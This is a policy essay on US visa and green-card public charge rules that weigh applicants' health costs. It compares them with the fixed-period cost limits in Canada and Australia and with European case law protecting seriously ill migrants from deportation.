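The State Department sent the instruction to its embassies and consulates in a cable dated 6 November 2025. The text became public through an unverified copy that immigration lawyers obtained and plaintiffs later filed in court (State Department, *Unofficial Copy of DOS Cable on Public Charge*, 2025).

Under the cable, an officer must refuse a visa if the applicant is more likely than not to become a public charge at any time. A public charge is someone who depends mainly on the government, through cash benefits or publicly funded long-term care in an institution. High medical bills therefore count only if they would lead to that kind of dependence. The officer weighs age, health, family, finances, education and skills, and no single factor decides the case, except that some applicants must have a sponsor with enough income.

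The health section lists heart and lung disease, cancer, diabetes, neurological disease and mental illness, and adds obesity because it raises the risk of other conditions. The doctor who examines applicants for permanent visas must comment on likely disability and the need for extensive care, but not on how long the applicant will live. The phrase "expected lifespan" also appears in the passages on age, savings, job skills, English and manual work. None of these passages includes a life table or other method for estimating lifespan.

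To forecast what a 45-year-old accountant with diabetes will pay for her own care, an immigration officer has to estimate how many more years she will live, what her care will cost each year and how much of it insurance will cover, including after she retires. If the officer overestimates her remaining years, her yearly costs and the share she must pay herself by 25% each, the forecast will be almost twice as high as it should be (1.25³ = 1.95).

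In *Immigrants with obesity, diabetes and other health problems may be denied visas* (Seitz, 2025), Charles Wheeler, a lawyer at the Catholic Legal Immigration Network (CLINIC), said that officers have no medical training and should not make such projections. He also thought the cable conflicted with the department's handbook, which forbids refusals based on "what if" scenarios.

The list of conditions is broad. *New Trump Administration Health-Related Visa Guidance Could Impact Millions of Noncitizens* (2025), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, found that 47% of noncitizen adults in the United States had ever had at least one of them or were obese, compared with 66% of citizens. Because the list covers so many people, the outcome depends heavily on the officer's guesses about money and time.

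### The rule of September 2026

People already living in the United States who apply for permanent residence (a green card) come under the Department of Homeland Security instead. Its 2022 rule defined a public charge much as the cable does. On 20 July 2026 the department published a new rule that removed the definition, effective 18 September. According to the National Law Review's *DHS Rescinds 2022 Public Charge Rule* (2026), officers may now consider any means-tested benefit received from that date, such as Medicaid or food aid, and any other information they find relevant.

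The department argued that the old rules had prevented officers from considering all of a person's circumstances. Jacobs (2025), writing for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, made the same argument in *DHS Proposes to Repeal Biden's Public Charge Regulation*. Critics at the Georgetown Center for Children and Families objected in *Trump Administration Issues Final Public Charge Rule And Ignores Public Comments* (2026) that officers now have "almost unlimited discretion".

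In August, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides these applications, issued *Public Charge Ground of Inadmissibility* (2026). The guidance describes the decision as "inherently subjective", but its health section protects applicants more than the cable does. Officers must not make diagnoses, should generally defer to the examining doctor's report and may not refuse anyone solely because of a disability. An applicant who is too ill to work can still qualify with enough income, savings or private insurance. The chapters on age and health refer to projected medical costs but set no period for the projection and name no model or life table.

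New York and 21 other states sued over the rule on 14 September, and cities including New York City, Chicago, San Francisco and Seattle filed a separate suit (Marcelo 2026, *States, cities sue over Trump rule seeking to deny green cards*). The rule took effect four days later with the lawsuits still pending.

The cable faces a separate lawsuit, which CLINIC and others filed in February 2026. The suit also challenged a January State Department policy that stopped immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries whom the department considered likely to use public benefits. On 21 August Judge Jeannette Vargas in New York struck down the January policy. *Federal Court Vacates State Department's 75-Country Immigrant Visa Suspension* (Mehta and Chowdhary, 2026) reports that officers still assessed each applicant but had to refuse even those who passed. The judge held that this discriminated by nationality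 and took away a decision that Congress had given to consular officers.

The plaintiffs had asked for an early ruling only on the January policy, so the judgment left the cable in place. Five days later they returned to court because officials were still denying or cancelling visa interviews, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *CLINIC v. Rubio* (2026).

A judge in Washington had reached a similar conclusion in July, in a case brought by a Brazilian who had invested $500,000 in an Arizona hotel to qualify for a green card. EB-5 Insights (2026) reports that he had since developed advanced, incurable cancer. An indefinite delay could therefore amount to a refusal. The judge ordered the State Department to decide his application individually but did not tell it what to decide.

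The two rulings would also matter if the State Department adopted a survival model. The law leaves the decision to the officer's opinion, so requiring officers to follow the model's result would raise the same objection as the January policy.

### Why a longer life looks more expensive

Even a perfectly accurate survival model would give misleading answers to the cable's question about lifetime costs. If care costs the same amount c each year, its expected total is c times the person's expected remaining years of life, so a better prognosis always means a higher expected cost. This example compares two people who each need $20,000 of care a year and whose lifespans are assumed to be known.

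| | Expected to live 30 years | Expected to live 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care over the whole lifespan | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of care over the next five years | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of ever needing institutional care, at a risk of 2% a year | 45% | 10% |

An officer who compares lifetime costs would prefer the applicant with the shorter life expectancy. A new drug that added ten years to either applicant's life would weaken that person's application. Discounting future costs by 3% a year narrows the gap, but the applicant expected to live longer still has the higher cost, at about $392,000 against $92,000.

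The last row shows that the words "at any time" have the same effect without reference to cost. At a constant risk of 2% a year, the chance of ever needing institutional care passes 50% after 35 years. A young applicant could therefore be "more likely than not" to become a public charge simply because they have more years ahead of them.

Lifetime costs also leave out taxes and private insurance. Suppose the first person works for 20 years, pays $15,000 a year in taxes and has private insurance that covers three-quarters of the care. The government collects $300,000 and spends $150,000. If the second person is too ill to work and has no insurance, the government spends $100,000 and collects nothing. Although the first person's care costs six times as much, that person leaves the government $250,000 better off than the second.

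### Foreign patients and missing records

A real model would add its own errors. Developers would probably train it on American patients, because those records are the easiest to get. An applicant from Nigeria or Vietnam may have had different infections, a different diet and years without treatment, so the same blood pressure or kidney value could carry a different risk. A model trained in the applicant's home country would instead predict survival under the care the applicant is about to leave.

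Missing records would distort comparisons between applicants. Someone who has never seen a specialist may have the same illnesses as someone from a country with thorough screening, but no recorded diagnoses. If the model treated missing information as normal, as researchers assumed hurried triage teams would, it would favour the applicant who had received less care.

Treatments and their prices also change over the decades that a lifetime forecast covers. Before about 2014, a forecast for someone with chronic hepatitis C would have included years of monitoring and possibly a liver transplant. Since then, two or three months of tablets have cured nearly everyone who takes them.

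An immigration authority would rarely discover that it had wrongly refused someone because of a health forecast. If it admits someone who then needs expensive care, the cost appears in its records, but if it refuses someone who would have stayed healthy and paid taxes, that person lives in another country and nobody checks the forecast against what happens to them. Retraining the model on admitted applicants would not supply these missing outcomes.

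### Fixed periods in Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia also refuse some applicants because of expected health costs, but they limit how far ahead officials look. Medical officers estimate the cost from the diagnosis and its severity. Neither country is known to use a survival model for this.

Canada may refuse an applicant whose condition would place "excessive demand" on health or social services. The limit, set at three times the average spending per person, was 27,162 Canadian dollars a year in 2025, or 135,810 over five years. Officers normally look five years ahead, or up to ten if they have evidence of significant costs later. They can also refuse someone whose treatment would lengthen waiting lists enough to increase illness or death among people in Canada. Refugees are exempt, as are the sponsored spouses, partners and dependent children of Canadians and permanent residents.

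Australia's limit applies to an applicant's total expected costs over a set period, and rose from 51,000 to 86,000 Australian dollars in July 2024. For most permanent visas the period is five years, or three for applicants aged 75 and over, but it can extend to ten for a permanent condition with a predictable course. Until 2019 officials could count costs over an applicant's remaining lifetime. Officials can waive the requirement for some visas, including those for partners, children and refugees, if the cost would not be "undue".

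The two currencies have similar values, so one example can show how the rules differ.

| Yearly cost of care | Canada, five years | Australia, five years | Australia, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| 20,000 | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| 30,000 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Canada's limit grows with the length of the period, so looking further ahead does not by itself count against an applicant. Australia's limit stays at 86,000 however long the period, so the applicant in the first row fails only because officials can predict that the condition will last. Even with a fixed period, a shorter life expectancy can help an applicant. Someone in Canada whose care costs 40,000 a year would exceed the five-year limit if officials expected them to live that long, but not if officials expected them to die after two years.

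Canada and Australia also differ on whether an applicant's own money matters. In *Hilewitz v. Canada* (2005), which concerned wealthy families whose children had intellectual disabilities, the Canadian Supreme Court required officers to consider whether a family could and would pay for social services itself. Australian officials instead estimate what a hypothetical person with the same condition would need, whether or not the applicant would use public services. Private insurance therefore doesn't help an applicant to Australia meet the limit.

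### What the tests save

A government that funds health care through taxes has a legitimate interest in what newcomers will cost. Without any test, some people might move mainly for treatment, much as people who know they are ill have a reason to buy life insurance. In Axios' *State Department says visas can be denied over diabetes, obesity*, a State Department spokesperson defended the cable on these grounds, saying that the immigration system should not be "a burden on the American taxpayer".

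The Department of Homeland Security expects its new rule to reduce federal and state spending on benefits by $130 billion over ten years, according to AAMC's *DHS Finalizes Expanded Public Charge Definition Used in Immigration Applications* (2026). The estimate is based on people leaving benefit programmes or never joining them, including 626,000 a year for Medicaid, and does not measure whether officers can tell which applicants will be expensive.

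KFF's *New Guidance on Public Charge Determinations Does Not Specify Key Concepts* (2026) estimates that between 1.4 and 4.1 million people in households with a noncitizen could leave Medicaid or the related children's programme. They include 560,000 to 1.7 million children who are American citizens and so would not be subject to the public charge test. The estimate is a scenario that assumes 10% to 30% of enrollees leave, rather than a measurement, and it includes people who leave because of other immigration-related fears.

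In 2018 the Canadian government estimated that its cost test for immigration applicants excluded about 1,000 people a year and saved about 0.1% of provincial and territorial health spending. That year it tripled the cost limit and stopped counting special education and personal support, after criticism that the test discriminated against disabled people. In 2016, Canada refused permanent residence to a university professor's family because one of the children had Down syndrome, then reversed the decision after a public outcry.

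Defenders of such a test can argue that it judges expected spending rather than disability. That is fair when the estimate reflects the person's actual needs and resources, as the Canadian court required in *Hilewitz*. The argument is much weaker when officials assign the same costs to everyone with a given diagnosis, and Australia has had to exempt its migration rules from its disability discrimination law. The USCIS guidance forbids refusal on disability alone, but an officer can still count a disability alongside a low income that the disability helped to cause.

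### When a forecast prevents removal

In Europe, a forecast of early death can help a sick migrant to stay. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids inhuman or degrading treatment, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to deportations. For years, the court used it to protect sick migrants almost only when they were already dying. In *N. v. the United Kingdom* (2008), it allowed the removal of a Ugandan woman whose HIV was stable on treatment, reasoning that states do not have to provide free and unlimited health care to every foreigner without a right to stay.

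The court lowered the threshold in *Paposhvili v. Belgium* (2016). Georgie Paposhvili, a Georgian with leukaemia, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, had lived in Belgium since 1998. Belgium had rejected his application to stay for medical reasons because of his criminal record, without assessing how deportation would affect his health. He died in June 2016, six months before the judgment. The court held that deporting him without that assessment would have violated Article 3. It extended protection to seriously ill people who are not close to death but who, without treatment, would face a rapid and irreversible decline that causes intense suffering or significantly shortens their lives.

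The authorities must compare the person's present health with how it would develop after removal. They must check whether treatment exists in the destination country and whether the person could get it, given its price, the distance and any help from family. As with estimating treatment benefit, this requires predicting survival with and without care. Suppose someone with HIV can expect to live 40 years with treatment and two without it. At $20,000 a year, treatment would cost $800,000 over their lifetime, which is a reason to refuse entry when lifetime costs are assessed. Under *Paposhvili*, the 38 years they would lose without treatment are a strong reason not to deport them.

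Judges have since had to decide how large a loss of life expectancy must be to count as "significant". In *AM (Zimbabwe)* (2020), another case about HIV, the UK Supreme Court read the word as "substantial" and said that the answer depends on age. It suggested that cutting life expectancy to two years might not be significant for a 74-year-old but might well be for someone aged 24. The test therefore considers remaining lifetime, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled out as a criterion for triage. The objection is weaker in immigration cases because protecting someone with more years to lose does not take treatment from another patient.

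The test also covers more than survival. In *Savran v. Denmark* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights applied the same threshold to a man with schizophrenia. It found that his deportation to Turkey had not violated Article 3 but had violated his right to private life. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a Russian cancer patient whose pain was treatable with medicinal cannabis in the Netherlands but not in Russia. It held that EU law bars a return that would expose a seriously ill person to a rapid, significant and permanent increase in pain. A survival model would not capture that harm if the patient lived just as long in either country.

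A model trained on Belgian or British patients could estimate survival with treatment, but not survival after removal. That depends on whether a particular person could get a particular drug in Tbilisi or Harare, which courts establish from doctors' statements and reports on the country.

The European court also divided the burden of proof between the migrant and the state. The migrant must first produce evidence of a real danger, and the state must then dispel any doubts about it. If serious doubts remain, the state may not deport the migrant unless it obtains an individual assurance from the destination country that treatment will be available. Under the American cable, the burden of proof stays with the applicant, so an officer who is unsure how long someone will live, or what their care will cost, can refuse the visa.
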